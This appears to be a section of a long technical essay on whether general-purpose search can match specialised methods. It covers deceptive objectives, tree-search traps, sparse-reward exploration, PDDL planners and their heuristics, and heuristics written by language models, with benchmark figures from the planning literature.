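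Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani (2018), in *When Hypermutations and Ageing Enable Artificial Immune Systems to Outperform Evolutionary Algorithms*, study an algorithm that is modelled on the immune system and does better still. It flips bits one after another until it finds an improvement or has flipped them all. On a similar trap, its time grows only like n² log n for a fixed number of candidates. But the long runs of flips slow the search on the easy objective, where a basic version of the algorithm takes on the order of n² log n steps, compared with n log n for flipping a single bit at a time.

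Corus and colleagues then construct an objective called HyperTrap that reverses the ranking. A narrow path leads to the best string, and a large region of good but inferior strings lies some distance away. The immune-system algorithm's long runs of flips almost always land it in that region, and it then needs exponential time. The simple evolutionary algorithm makes small changes, stays on the path, and almost always finishes in little more than n³ steps.

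### Writing the candidates differently

Deception also depends on how the search represents its candidates. A genetic algorithm favours parts of strings that appear in many high-scoring candidates. In the ten-bit trap, strings that start with 0 score 4.5 on average and strings that start with 1 score about 3.5, although the best string starts with 1. In *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, Liepins and Vose (1991) call a function fully deceptive if every comparison of this kind favours the complement of the best string, and fully easy if every comparison favours the best string.

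Their example of a fully deceptive function is almost identical to the ten-bit trap, and changing the code makes it fully easy. In the new ten-bit code, a string with an even number of ones stands for its own first nine bits followed by a 0, and a string with an odd number of ones stands for the complement of its first nine bits followed by a 1. All zeros is still written as all zeros, but all ones is now written as 0000000001, so the two are one flip apart.

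The new code helps steepest ascent much less. On the recoded trap, steepest ascent reaches the best string from only 56 of the 1,024 starting points, because the code creates new dead ends elsewhere. An objective that is "fully easy" by a standard designed for genetic algorithms can therefore still be hard for a method that makes different moves.

### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley ran the best-known demonstration of deception. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit, and it succeeded if it finished within five units of the exit. One version of the evolutionary algorithm favoured networks whose robots finished closer to the exit, measured in a straight line. Another, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots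 had. A third chose networks at random. Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends brought the robot close to the exit, and the correct route first led away from it. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing at random. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed a third as many trials as the search that rewarded closeness.

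The third row is the main evidence against novelty search as a general remedy. With two walls gone, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering into empty space, which taught it nothing about the maze. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that combines novelty with objectives, likewise lists poor performance in large search spaces as a drawback.

Novelty search also depended on its designers choosing a helpful definition of novelty. They used the robot's final position, and the goal was itself a final position. When they used the distance to the exit instead, so that all places equally far from the exit counted as the same, the success rate fell to 11 of 40. The definition didn't have to be precise, though. Recording 200 positions along each route made no significant difference, and a grid that distinguished only 16 areas made the search about three times slower.

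Lehman and Stanley suggest that pursuing the objective at all may be the problem, but the robot's goal was to reach the exit, and straight-line distance was only a heuristic for it. Walking distance around the walls would have tracked real progress, and a planner with a map could calculate it. The experiment is strong evidence that a plausible heuristic can be worse than useless, but much weaker evidence that reaching the exit is hard for a general agent.

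### Tree search and delayed rewards

Deceptive objectives can also defeat methods that look many steps ahead. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible sequences of actions by sampling them, and returns most often to those that have gone well. In its standard form, called UCT, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × √(log N / n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average reward so far after action a, N is the number of visits to the current state, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried a there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

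In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) devised a bad case for this method. The agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. With 20 steps, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all the way gives 1. The alternatives the search samples get worse as it moves along this best path, so the average reward for continuing stays below the reward for stopping.

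Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired a gap in the original proof and extended the result to the rule in the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. If a point on the best path needs m visits, the point before it needs at least (m/cD)². With c = 2 and D = 20, a million visits at one point require 625 million at the one before, and about 2.4 × 10^14 at the one before that. The total number of trials before the search first finds the best reward is at least

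2^(2^k), where k is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down.

For 20 steps this is 2^256, or about 10^77. Trying every possible sequence of 20 two-way choices would take about a million trials.

The bound assumes that the program starts with no preference between stopping and continuing, and that it keeps revisiting endings whose rewards are already known. A good learned preference, or a rule against such revisits, could avoid the problem. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer version of UCT with larger bonuses, but it loses much of UCT's advantage on easy problems. If one first move always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, the safer version would still try both almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with D.

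### Traps in chess

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) found a similar weakness in chess. They define a trap as a position, reached by one bad move, from which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of positions after 47 half-moves carried the risk of a shallow trap. Such traps are rare or absent in Go, where territory across the whole board determines the winner.

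Minimax search, the traditional method in chess programs, examines every line of play to a fixed depth and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. It therefore finds every trap within that depth. UCT recognised traps of depth 3 but usually missed those of depths 5 and 7. In one position with a depth-5 trap, it rated the losing move about as highly as the best one, far above the correct value of −1. Even when UCT started inside such a trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, its estimate stayed above −0.15. It spent about 70% of its effort on lines deeper than the forced win.

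Whether UCT or minimax played better depended on the available heuristic as well as on the game. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman removed all chess knowledge except the rules from both programs. UCT then scored 74% against minimax searching two half-moves ahead and 96% against minimax searching six ahead, with both programs examining about the same number of positions. When both programs could use a good chess heuristic, the ranking reversed, and UCT with 50,000 iterations was only about as strong as minimax searching two half-moves ahead.

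Later programs overcame much of this weakness. *Search-contempt* (2025) recounts that AlphaZero became the strongest chess program in 2017 using Monte Carlo tree search. Without drawing on human chess strategy, it trained a neural network on tens of millions of games against itself to suggest moves and judge positions. Generating those games cost millions of dollars in computation. The objective was still to win at chess, but the learned heuristic made it far easier for this kind of search.

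### When rewards are rare

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) explains that when rewards are sparse and the first one requires an exact sequence of N actions, an agent acting at random needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with N. Its example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and avoids enemies. Random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. DQN, a learning program that had done well on many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

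One remedy was an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the 2017 work, an agent found a small reward in a dead end and kept returning to it for several episodes, until the bonus for new places led it to go the other way. Bonuses helped but didn't solve the game. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that agents with simple bonuses never scored above 10,000.

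*Go-Explore* (2019) identifies two likely reasons, which it calls detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent uses up the bonus near one promising area, moves elsewhere and loses track of the first area. In derailment, the agent's random exploratory actions can stop it from getting back to a distant area. The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of promising situations and returns to one of them before exploring. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that the algorithm improved scores on Montezuma's Revenge by orders of magnitude and solved every Atari game on which earlier algorithms had failed to beat people. It also learned a robot task with very rare rewards, picking up and placing objects.

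Returning to saved positions can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose success requires 40 correct two-way choices in a row. A random agent that starts from the beginning each time needs about 2^40 attempts, or roughly a trillion. If it can save its position after every five correct choices and restart from there, it needs about 32 attempts for each of eight stages, or 256 in all. The agent must be able to recognise which positions are worth saving. In a game of connected rooms, reaching a new room is a good sign that the position is worth saving.

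This remedy suits an agent that plans with a world model. A robot in a building has to find its way back to a promising place, but a search inside a model can restore any earlier state at once. The Atari agents also started without knowing that keys open doors. An agent that knows this can set itself the subgoal of getting the key long before the game gives any reward. Similarly, a programming agent whose only goal is a working program may get no feedback from that goal until the end, but it can learn a lot along the way by running parts of the program and reading the error messages.

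### A stock of search methods

How hard these objectives are depends on the combination of objective, representation and method. No single simple method handles all of them efficiently, so a general agent needs several methods and a way to choose among them.

An agent can limit the time it loses to a bad choice of method. If it has ten methods, it can give each a tenth of its computing time, and will then take at most ten times as long as the best one would alone. By the competitive standard, this factor is modest compared with the 10^30 of Levin search. Blind guessing is worth including among the ten. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (2012) shows that it beats the simple evolutionary algorithm on a fully deceptive function, and the time blind guessing takes never grows faster than the number of candidates.

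The guarantee covers only objectives that at least one of the ten methods can solve, and using a thousand methods would raise the slowdown to a factor of a thousand. To do better, the agent must predict which method will work. Forrest and Jones (1995) proposed measuring how closely candidates' scores track their distance from the best candidate. The measure correctly identified some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as hard, but they tested it on problems whose best candidates were already known. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* concludes that deception is only one of several independent features that cause difficulty.

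An agent that can read its objective has an advantage here too. The definition of the ten-bit trap includes the best string, so the agent doesn't need to search for it. When the definition is less helpful, the agent can learn from experience which methods suit which kinds of problem. A search that chooses its methods this way is still general, because it accepts any objective as input. Deceptive objectives therefore refute the premise of efficient search for a single fixed method, but a general search that adapts its methods could still be efficient for a wide range of objectives.

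### How often useful objectives are deceptive

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman argue that people seldom reach ambitious goals by aiming at them. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll, for example, although no one in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it. *NOVELEAT* describes an experiment in which researchers set an evolutionary algorithm the target of reproducing pictures that people had evolved on the website Picbreeder. The algorithm could not reproduce them to the same standard.

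These cases show that deception affects some creative work, but they don't show how common it is. Stories about famous innovations leave out the many goals that people reach by ordinary planning, such as building a bridge. Researchers also disagree about how much deception matters. According to Lehman and Stanley, one researcher had concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging, while others thought the field overemphasised it. One of the few measurements comes from chess. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, Ramanujan and colleagues found at least one position where a search two half-moves deep badly misjudged the best move, compared with a search eight half-moves deep.

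The chess result suggests that deception depends heavily on how far ahead a search looks. Many ordinary objectives would mislead an agent that judged its progress from day to day. A paperclip maker that spends a year building a factory makes fewer paperclips that year than one that bends wire by hand, and a student earns less than someone who starts work right away. An agent whose world model covers the whole period predicts that the early loss will lead to more paperclips or higher earnings overall.

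None of this makes strange objectives more deceptive than humane ones, since medical research has dead ends just as paperclip production does. People have an advantage with familiar goals because earlier generations already found many of the intermediate steps. An agent with an unfamiliar goal might have to find some of those steps itself, although a paperclip maker could still use most of what people know about steel.

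## How domain-independent planners work and how they compare with specialised solvers

Domain-independent planners are the closest working examples of objective-agnostic search. They solve any problem written in a standard language without domain-specific code, and they calculate their heuristics from the problem's description. Researchers have compared them with specialised programs for decades, and the results give some evidence of how much less efficient general search is.

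### A delivery problem in PDDL

Most of these planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists some objects, the facts that can hold between them, the actions that change those facts, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that the goal requires. Suppose the objects are a truck, a package and three towns, with roads joining A to B and B to C. The truck starts at A and the package at B. There are three kinds of action:

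| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Truck at X, road from X to Y | Truck at Y | Truck at X |
| Load at X | Truck at X, package at X | Package in truck | Package at X |
| Unload at X | Truck at X, package in truck | Package at X | Package in truck |

If the goal is to have the package at C, the shortest plan has four steps: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload.

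Planners usually search forward from the starting state using a heuristic h. Greedy best-first search extends the state with the lowest h, while A\* extends the state with the lowest sum of h and the cost so far. Greedy best-first search often finds a plan sooner than A\*, but the plan may be longer than necessary.

### Ignoring what actions undo

Delete relaxation produces a heuristic for any problem in this form. The planner ignores everything in the "Makes false" column, so a fact that becomes true stays true. For example, after driving from A to B, the truck counts as being in both towns. The planner solves this easier problem and uses the number of actions in the solution to estimate how many the original problem needs. This estimate is called the FF heuristic, after the Fast-Forward (FF) planner.

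For the delivery problem, the planner first works forwards, adding every fact that the available actions can make true.

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Truck at A, package at B |
| 1 | Truck at B |
| 2 | Truck at C, package in truck |
| 3 | Package at C, package at A |

It then works backwards from the goal. Getting the package to C requires unloading it there, so the truck must be at C and the package must be in the truck. These facts require driving from B to C and loading the package at B. Both actions require the truck to be at B, so it must drive there from A. That makes four actions, so h is 4.

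Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) prove in *The FF Planning System* that this calculation takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF uses whatever plan the backward pass produces. The method still improved on HSP, an earlier planner that estimated the number of actions needed for each goal separately and added the results. With two packages waiting at B, HSP would count the drive to B twice, while FF would count it once.

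The estimates then guide the search. Once the truck reaches B, loading the package lowers the estimate to 2. Driving on to C without the package would leave it at 3, and returning to A would raise it to 4. Greedy search therefore loads the package.

The goal is an input to this calculation, so a new goal needs no new programming:

| Goal | Estimate | Shortest real plan |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at C | 2 | 2 |
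| Package at C | 4 | 4 |
| Package at A | 3 | 4 |
| Package at C and truck at A | 4 | 6 |

The last two estimates are too low because the truck never stops being at A in the relaxed problem.

Delete relaxation also partly solves the problem with Rob's coffee heuristic, which misled the search when his goal changed to delivering the mail. For the mail goal, the FF estimate starts at 4, while the true cost is 5. Every possible first step, including the correct one, leaves the estimate at 4, but picking up the mail on the second step lowers it to 3. The heuristic doesn't help Rob choose his first step, but it doesn't favour a wrong one. When no step lowers the estimate, FF's search procedure looks further ahead until it finds a state with a lower one.

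### Pattern databases and landmarks

A pattern database is a table of exact distances to the goal in a simplified version of the problem. As Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, the planner keeps a few of the problem's variables and ignores the rest. If it keeps only the package's position, getting the package from B to C takes two steps, loading and unloading, so the estimate is 2. Such estimates are never too high, so A\* can use them to find a shortest plan. Keeping more variables makes the estimates more accurate, but the table grows exponentially, so planners often combine several small tables. Each table holds distances to one goal, so the planner must calculate new tables when the goal changes.

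A landmark is a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. To get the package to C, the truck must visit B and C, and the package must be in the truck. A planner can test a fact by removing every action that makes it true. If the goal is then unreachable even with delete relaxation, the fact is a landmark. The planner can use the number of landmarks still to be reached as a heuristic. LAMA, a planner from 2008 that is still a standard baseline, uses both landmarks and the FF heuristic.

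### Where delete relaxation misleads

Delete relaxation works best when actions are easy to reverse or their side effects do little harm. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 standard domains, which are families of problems with the same kinds of action. In 24 of them, the relaxed problem reveals every dead end (a state from which the goal is unreachable). In 12 of those 24, FF's search would always finish in polynomial time if it could use the length of the shortest relaxed plan.

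Hoffmann and Nebel tuned FF on eight common test domains and acknowledge that this biased the planner towards those domains. They also observe that in almost all the test domains of the time, a plan could be found in polynomial time, though not necessarily a shortest one. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, so FF's success depended on the kinds of problem people chose as test domains.

The Spanner domain shows how the delete-relaxation heuristic can fail. A worker walks along a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once, so a worker who walks past a needed one can no longer reach the goal. Delete relaxation ignores that spanners are used up, so a single spanner appears to be enough for every nut.

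Suppose there are two nuts, and the worker is holding one spanner and standing beside the other, one step from the gate. Picking up the second spanner leaves the estimate at 3 (one step and two nuts to tighten). Walking to the gate lowers it to 2, so greedy search leaves the second spanner behind and reaches a dead end after tightening the first nut. With two spanners it can quickly backtrack, but with many spanners there are a huge number of ways to arrive with too few.

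*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* tested six general heuristics on 90 Spanner problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Greedy search solved 30 problems with each heuristic, the same number as a search with no heuristic. A specialised program can find a shortest plan in polynomial time by picking up the first n spanners when there are n nuts.

Not all general planners stop at 30, however. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fast Downward Stone Soup, which divides its time among several methods, scored 60.7 out of 90 on Spanner. Each problem is worth at most one point, so the planner must have solved at least 61 problems.

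### Blocksworld and Sokoban

In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A simple specialised method that always works is to put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. It moves each block at most twice, so the competition's largest test problem, with 488 blocks, needs no more than 976 moves. The resulting plan is at most about twice as long as the shortest possible one.

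The six general heuristics solved only 27 to 44 of the 90 Blocksworld problems. One difficulty is that delete relaxation ignores the order of stacking, so a plan can put block A on block B and then pick up B as if nothing were on top of it. A learned policy described in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) solved all 90, so the problems are easy for a program that has found the right strategy.

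Sokoban is hard even for specialised solvers. The player pushes boxes through a maze onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Delete relaxation treats a square as still empty after a box moves onto it, so the resulting estimate misses many of the ways boxes block each other.

Shoham and Schaeffer, in *The FESS Algorithm*, describe the first program to solve all 90 puzzles in XSokoban, a standard test set. It took less than four minutes in total, although the usual limit is ten minutes per puzzle. An earlier specialised program, Rolling Stone, had solved 59. The new program tracks four features of a position:

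- how many boxes are on their targets, counted in a planned order;
- how many separate regions the boxes divide the board into;
- how many links between rooms the boxes obstruct;
- how many boxes are in areas that will soon be blocked off.

General planners have lagged far behind specialised solvers. According to *Pushing the Limits* (1999), the general planner Blackbox needed 3 seconds for a trivial Sokoban problem with 1,032 states and 90 seconds for one with 23,184. In the more recent tests, the six general heuristics each solved between 33 and 43 of 90 competition puzzles. These scores are not directly comparable with the XSokoban results, because some competition puzzles are much larger, with up to 79 boxes.

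The specialised solvers' advantage also took almost 25 years of research to build, and a fair comparison should count that effort. Automatic specialisation was less successful. A heuristic that a program learned from Sokoban examples solved 38 of the competition puzzles, fewer than the best general heuristic.

### Competition results

General planners have improved greatly since the first International Planning Competition in 1998. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners on the same modern computers, using problems from 42 domains. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 problems, FF from 2000 solved 537, and the best from 2023 solved 953. On an older collection of test problems, *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) reports that its best general planner solved 1,655 of 1,831, or about 90%.

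Faster computers cannot explain the improvement that *Planner Museum* reports, but no planner is best in every domain. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in a domain called Scanalyzer, while almost every other planner solved 20 or fewer. SimPlanner, from 2002, solved roughly twice as many satellite-scheduling problems as recent planners. Lequen and colleagues also excluded the SGPlan family of planners because its 2008 competition entry had secretly relied on knowledge of particular domains.

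The 2023 competition included a track for programs that first learn from examples in a domain and then solve new problems in it. The winner scored 508.5 out of 900, lower than two general planners that the organisers ran for comparison, LAMA (517.6) and Fast Downward Stone Soup (574.1).

Newer learning methods do better. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) presents Moose, a program that learns reusable plans for a domain. Moose solved an average of 719.6 out of 720 problems in eight domains, while the general planner LAMA solved 558. The gap ranged from one problem in Satellite to 41 in Barman, a domain about mixing drinks. When the task was to find the shortest plan, Moose solved 183 of 240 problems and the best general planner solved 154, although in the Logistics domain the general planner Scorpion solved 22 problems and Moose solved 15.

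A large overall gap can come from a single domain. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), the best set of learned policies solved 1,573 of 1,576 problems and LAMA solved 1,437. Almost all of LAMA's shortfall was in Goldminer, where it solved 222 of 359 problems and the learned policies solved them all. On the other ten domains combined, LAMA solved 1,215 problems and the learned policies 1,214.

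These scores count problems solved within a time limit, so they don't show how many times slower the general planner is. A planner that misses the largest problems might need twice as long or a million times as long. Blocksworld is the clearest case where general planners might fail the competitive standard of efficiency, because the specialised method needs only a couple of moves per block and hardly any search. If a general planner's search grows exponentially with the number of blocks, its slowdown relative to the specialised method will eventually exceed any fixed factor.

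### Weak and strong methods

AI researchers have long debated how much a program should rely on general search and how much on knowledge. Newell called general techniques such as heuristic search "weak methods". They need little information about a problem, so they apply widely, but they offer little assurance of solving it quickly. A strong method, such as using algebra to solve AX + B = CX + D, works only on problems of a particular form and exploits that form.

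Edward Feigenbaum helped develop DENDRAL, a program begun in the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He argued that a program's expertise comes mainly from its knowledge of its subject, and much less from its method of reasoning. The success of specialised Sokoban programs supports his view. But the same knowledge can serve many objectives. Chemistry, for example, is useful for making both medicines and poisons. Feigenbaum's argument is therefore much stronger against search without knowledge than against the orthogonality thesis.

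### Changing the domain or changing the goal

Moving from delivery trucks to Sokoban changes the domain, because the available actions differ, while sending the package to A instead of C changes only the goal. Most evidence from planning research is about changes of domain. But the argument from swapping objectives is mainly about changes of goal, since an agent that wants paperclips acts in the same world as one that wants to cure diseases.

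The learned planners in these comparisons specialise in a domain but still accept different goals within it. Moose's advantage over LAMA is therefore evidence that knowledge of the domain makes search faster, but not that an efficient search must be built for one objective.

However, the goals within a test domain are usually very similar. Every Sokoban goal is to put boxes on targets, and specialised programs exploit even narrower patterns. Sokoban Solver Statistics' *XSokoban* notes that all 90 puzzles in the set have their targets clustered in one corner or room, and that solvers often use algorithms designed for this arrangement. If the goal were to push the boxes as far apart as possible, counting the boxes on targets would be useless, although the rules for which pushes are possible would still apply.

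A new goal can also make the same domain much easier. If the worker in the Spanner domain only had to reach the gate, walking past spanners would be harmless and the FF estimate would be exactly right. Whether the heuristic fails in this domain depends on both the actions and the goal. Tests with similar goals therefore give little information about how efficiency varies across the very different goals an agent in one world could have.

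### Goals that need different machinery

The FF heuristic, pattern databases and landmarks were designed for reachability goals, which require certain facts to be true at the end of the plan. Other kinds of goals need changes to the planner.

**Numeric goals** involve quantities, such as having at least 10 litres of fuel. Delete relaxation does not carry over directly, because no effect on a number is always harmful. Using fuel makes it harder to have at least 10 litres but easier to have at most 10. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) adapts the relaxation to numbers, and Heidelberg University's *Count Downward* adapts pattern databases. Numbers can also create infinitely many states, and Taitler and colleagues note that numeric planning is undecidable in general, so no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists.

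Performance on numeric problems depends heavily on the method. Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, compared several general planners on 360 problems. Four individual methods solved between 144 and 217. A combination of six methods solved 295, but its designers had chosen the six based on their results on the same problems. In a sailing domain, one method solved 16 of 20 problems and another solved none.

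**Temporal goals** involve deadlines and overlapping actions. A planner must track which facts are true, which actions are still running and when each will finish. *Two papers accepted at ICAPS 2026* (La Farciola, 2026) describes work on automated warehouses, where the system must decide whether, when and how to carry out each task within limits on time, resources and movement.

**Preference-weighted goals** let the planner skip goals that cost more to achieve than they are worth. Suppose delivering the package to C is worth 10 points, returning the truck to A is worth 1, and each step costs 1. Delivering the package takes four steps and earns a net 6 points. Returning the truck as well takes six steps in total and earns a net 5, so the truck should stay at C. A planner that minimises cost can handle this if a programmer adds an action called "give up on returning the truck" with a cost of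 1. The lowest-cost plan then costs 5, compared with 6 for returning the truck. This conversion is easy, but the planner has to find a low-cost plan, which is often much harder than finding any plan.

Some goals are difficult even to write in PDDL. One of Tuisov and colleagues' test problems is to use arithmetic to produce a twin prime (a prime that differs by 2 from another prime) above a given size. They wrote the goal test in an ordinary programming language instead. This allows almost any goal that a computer can check, but it removes the structured description that delete relaxation, pattern databases and landmarks need. A planner that accepts more kinds of goal may therefore have less information for finding a heuristic.

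## Making a new heuristic for each new objective

Rob's coffee heuristic misdirected his search as soon as his goal changed to the mail, and no agent could store a separate heuristic for every goal it might have. Defenders of general-purpose search reply that an agent doesn't need to store them all if it can make a suitable one whenever its objective changes. Its search would still be general, and its efficiency would depend largely on how much work it takes to make each new heuristic.

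### Wentworth's argument

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth begins *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) with the varied jobs an acquaintance did over a couple of years, which included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, and moderating online debates. The acquaintance did most of these jobs only once, and did them reasonably well. A heuristic for finding a route, such as moving closer to the destination, is no use for moderating a debate, but he evidently didn't have to learn a new set of heuristics for each job.

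Wentworth gives two explanations. First, many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the particular goal. Second, there are general methods for generating heuristics. His main example is problem relaxation, which the FF planner uses when it ignores what actions undo. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first ignore everything except time and look for a gap in the calendar, then bring back the other constraints, such as getting frozen food home quickly. Wentworth calls relaxation an "existence proof" for general-purpose generators of heuristics. He expects a general search to solve a broad range of problems in a realistic environment, but not every problem.

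FF supports the existence claim, since it calculates a heuristic for any goal in the standard planning language. But an easily generated heuristic may still be bad, as in the Spanner domain. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Leon Lang objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because the agent must already understand the problem well enough to know what to ignore. With ten constraints, there are 1,024 possible choices of which to keep. A shopper who kept only the need for fuel in the car would rule out hardly any plans. FF avoids this choice by relaxing every problem in the same way. This lets it run automatically, but it ignores the fact that spanners get used up, even when that is the most important constraint.

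### When a new heuristic pays for itself

Suppose a general search costs g per task. For a building cost of C, the agent can make a specialised heuristic that lowers the cost to s per task. Then n tasks cost n × g with the general search and C + n × s with the specialised one, so the heuristic pays for itself after

C/(g − s)

tasks. If it takes 9,000 seconds to build and reduces the time per task from 100 seconds to 10, the break-even point is 9,000/90 = 100 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the specialised search takes 19,000 seconds in total and the general one takes 100,000.

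For a one-off task, building a heuristic saves time only if C is less than g − s. In this example, the agent would spend 9,010 seconds on a task that general search finishes in 100. But search times can grow exponentially, so g may be enormous. If the general search would take a year, spending 9,000 seconds to build a heuristic is worthwhile even for a single task.

An agent that doesn't know which case it is in can split its time equally between the two options. This takes at most twice as long as using the better option alone.

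A one-off objective can also contain many similar tasks. An agent that wants paperclips may plan thousands of steel deliveries, and one delivery heuristic could work for all of them. The formula therefore favours building a heuristic when an agent keeps the same final goal for a long time, as the agents discussed under the orthogonality thesis usually do.

### Language models as heuristic writers

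Specialised heuristics used to require either an expert or a learning program trained on the domain. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp used large language models to write them instead. For each of eight planning domains, they gave a model the domain's description, two of its tasks and sample heuristics from two other domains, and asked it to write a heuristic in Python. They repeated the request 25 times, tested every candidate on 99 training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most.

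The selected heuristic then guided a greedy search on 90 new tasks, which were generally much larger. In Blocksworld, for example, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. A bad heuristic could slow the search but couldn't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself applied the rules for each action. The table shows how many test tasks the same planner solved with no heuristic, with the FF heuristic, and with the heuristics from the best language model, DeepSeek R1.

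| Domain | No heuristic | FF | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
| *Total of 720* | *120* | *243* | *373* |

The largest gains were in Blocksworld and Spanner, where simple heuristics work well. The Blocksworld heuristic counts two actions for each misplaced block and two for every block on top of it. The Spanner heuristic assigns the nearest unused spanner to each loose nut and adds a million to its estimate for any nut left without one. This penalty strongly steers the search away from plans that walk past a needed spanner.

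The new heuristics didn't help in Sokoban, and in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, they did worse than FF. Still, they solved 373 problems in total, more than the 324 solved by the best general heuristic in a much faster planner written in C++.

The 25 candidates cost less than 77 cents per domain, but that price covers only the language model. R1 took between five and seven hours to write them, and the experiment allowed up to 24 hours per domain for writing and testing. If writing and testing took all 24 hours, the heuristic would make up that time after 48 tasks if it saved the full 30-minute time limit on each. A faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote its candidates in a little over five minutes, and the selected heuristics solved 305 tasks.

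### Heuristics that never overestimate

R1's heuristics sometimes overestimate, so A\* can't use them to guarantee a shortest plan. In June 2026, Phung and colleagues avoided this problem by using a language model to write programs that choose patterns for pattern databases. These databases never overestimate, whichever patterns the program chooses. For each domain, the model modified the more successful programs over 100 rounds.

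One of the strongest general methods spends up to 100 seconds choosing patterns for each task, while the evolved programs take almost no time. Using the evolved programs moves computing time from g to C in the formula. They solved 61 of 210 test tasks, compared with 75 for the best general method. The gap came from Miconic, a lift-scheduling domain, where they solved 4 tasks and the general method solved 20. In the other six domains combined, they solved 57 and the general method solved 55.

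Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, which appeared in October, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof that it never overestimates. A computer checks the proof in the language Lean. For Spanner, the heuristic is

h = N + max(0, N − K) + D,

where N is the number of loose nuts, K is the number of usable spanners the worker is carrying, and D is the distance to the gate. If the spanners in hand and within reach are fewer than the loose nuts, the search abandons the state. In the earlier example, a worker one step from the gate had one spanner in hand, another within reach and two nuts to tighten.

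| Situation | FF estimate | New estimate | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After picking up the second spanner | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After walking to the gate without it | 2 | Dead end | Goal unreachable |

FF favours the fatal move, which the new heuristic rules out. With a limit of 300 seconds per task, LeanPlan solved 72 of 90 Spanner tasks, compared with 30 for Scorpion, a leading general planner. Across 13 domains, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks and Scorpion solved 272. In five of those domains, Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan, but by no more than three in each.

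Building each heuristic and its proof took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average. If a heuristic saved the full 300 seconds on every task, it would save as much time as it took to build after 14 tasks.

Language models can also improve general heuristics. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, evolved heuristics that work in any domain, at an average cost of $16 to $33 per run. The best one solved 368 of 720 tasks in domains it had not trained on, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing general heuristics. The evolved heuristic starts from the FF estimate and adds a penalty when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable, which often means they would interfere with each other in the real task. The gain is much smaller than R1's gain over FF, but the heuristic only has to be paid for once to cover every domain.

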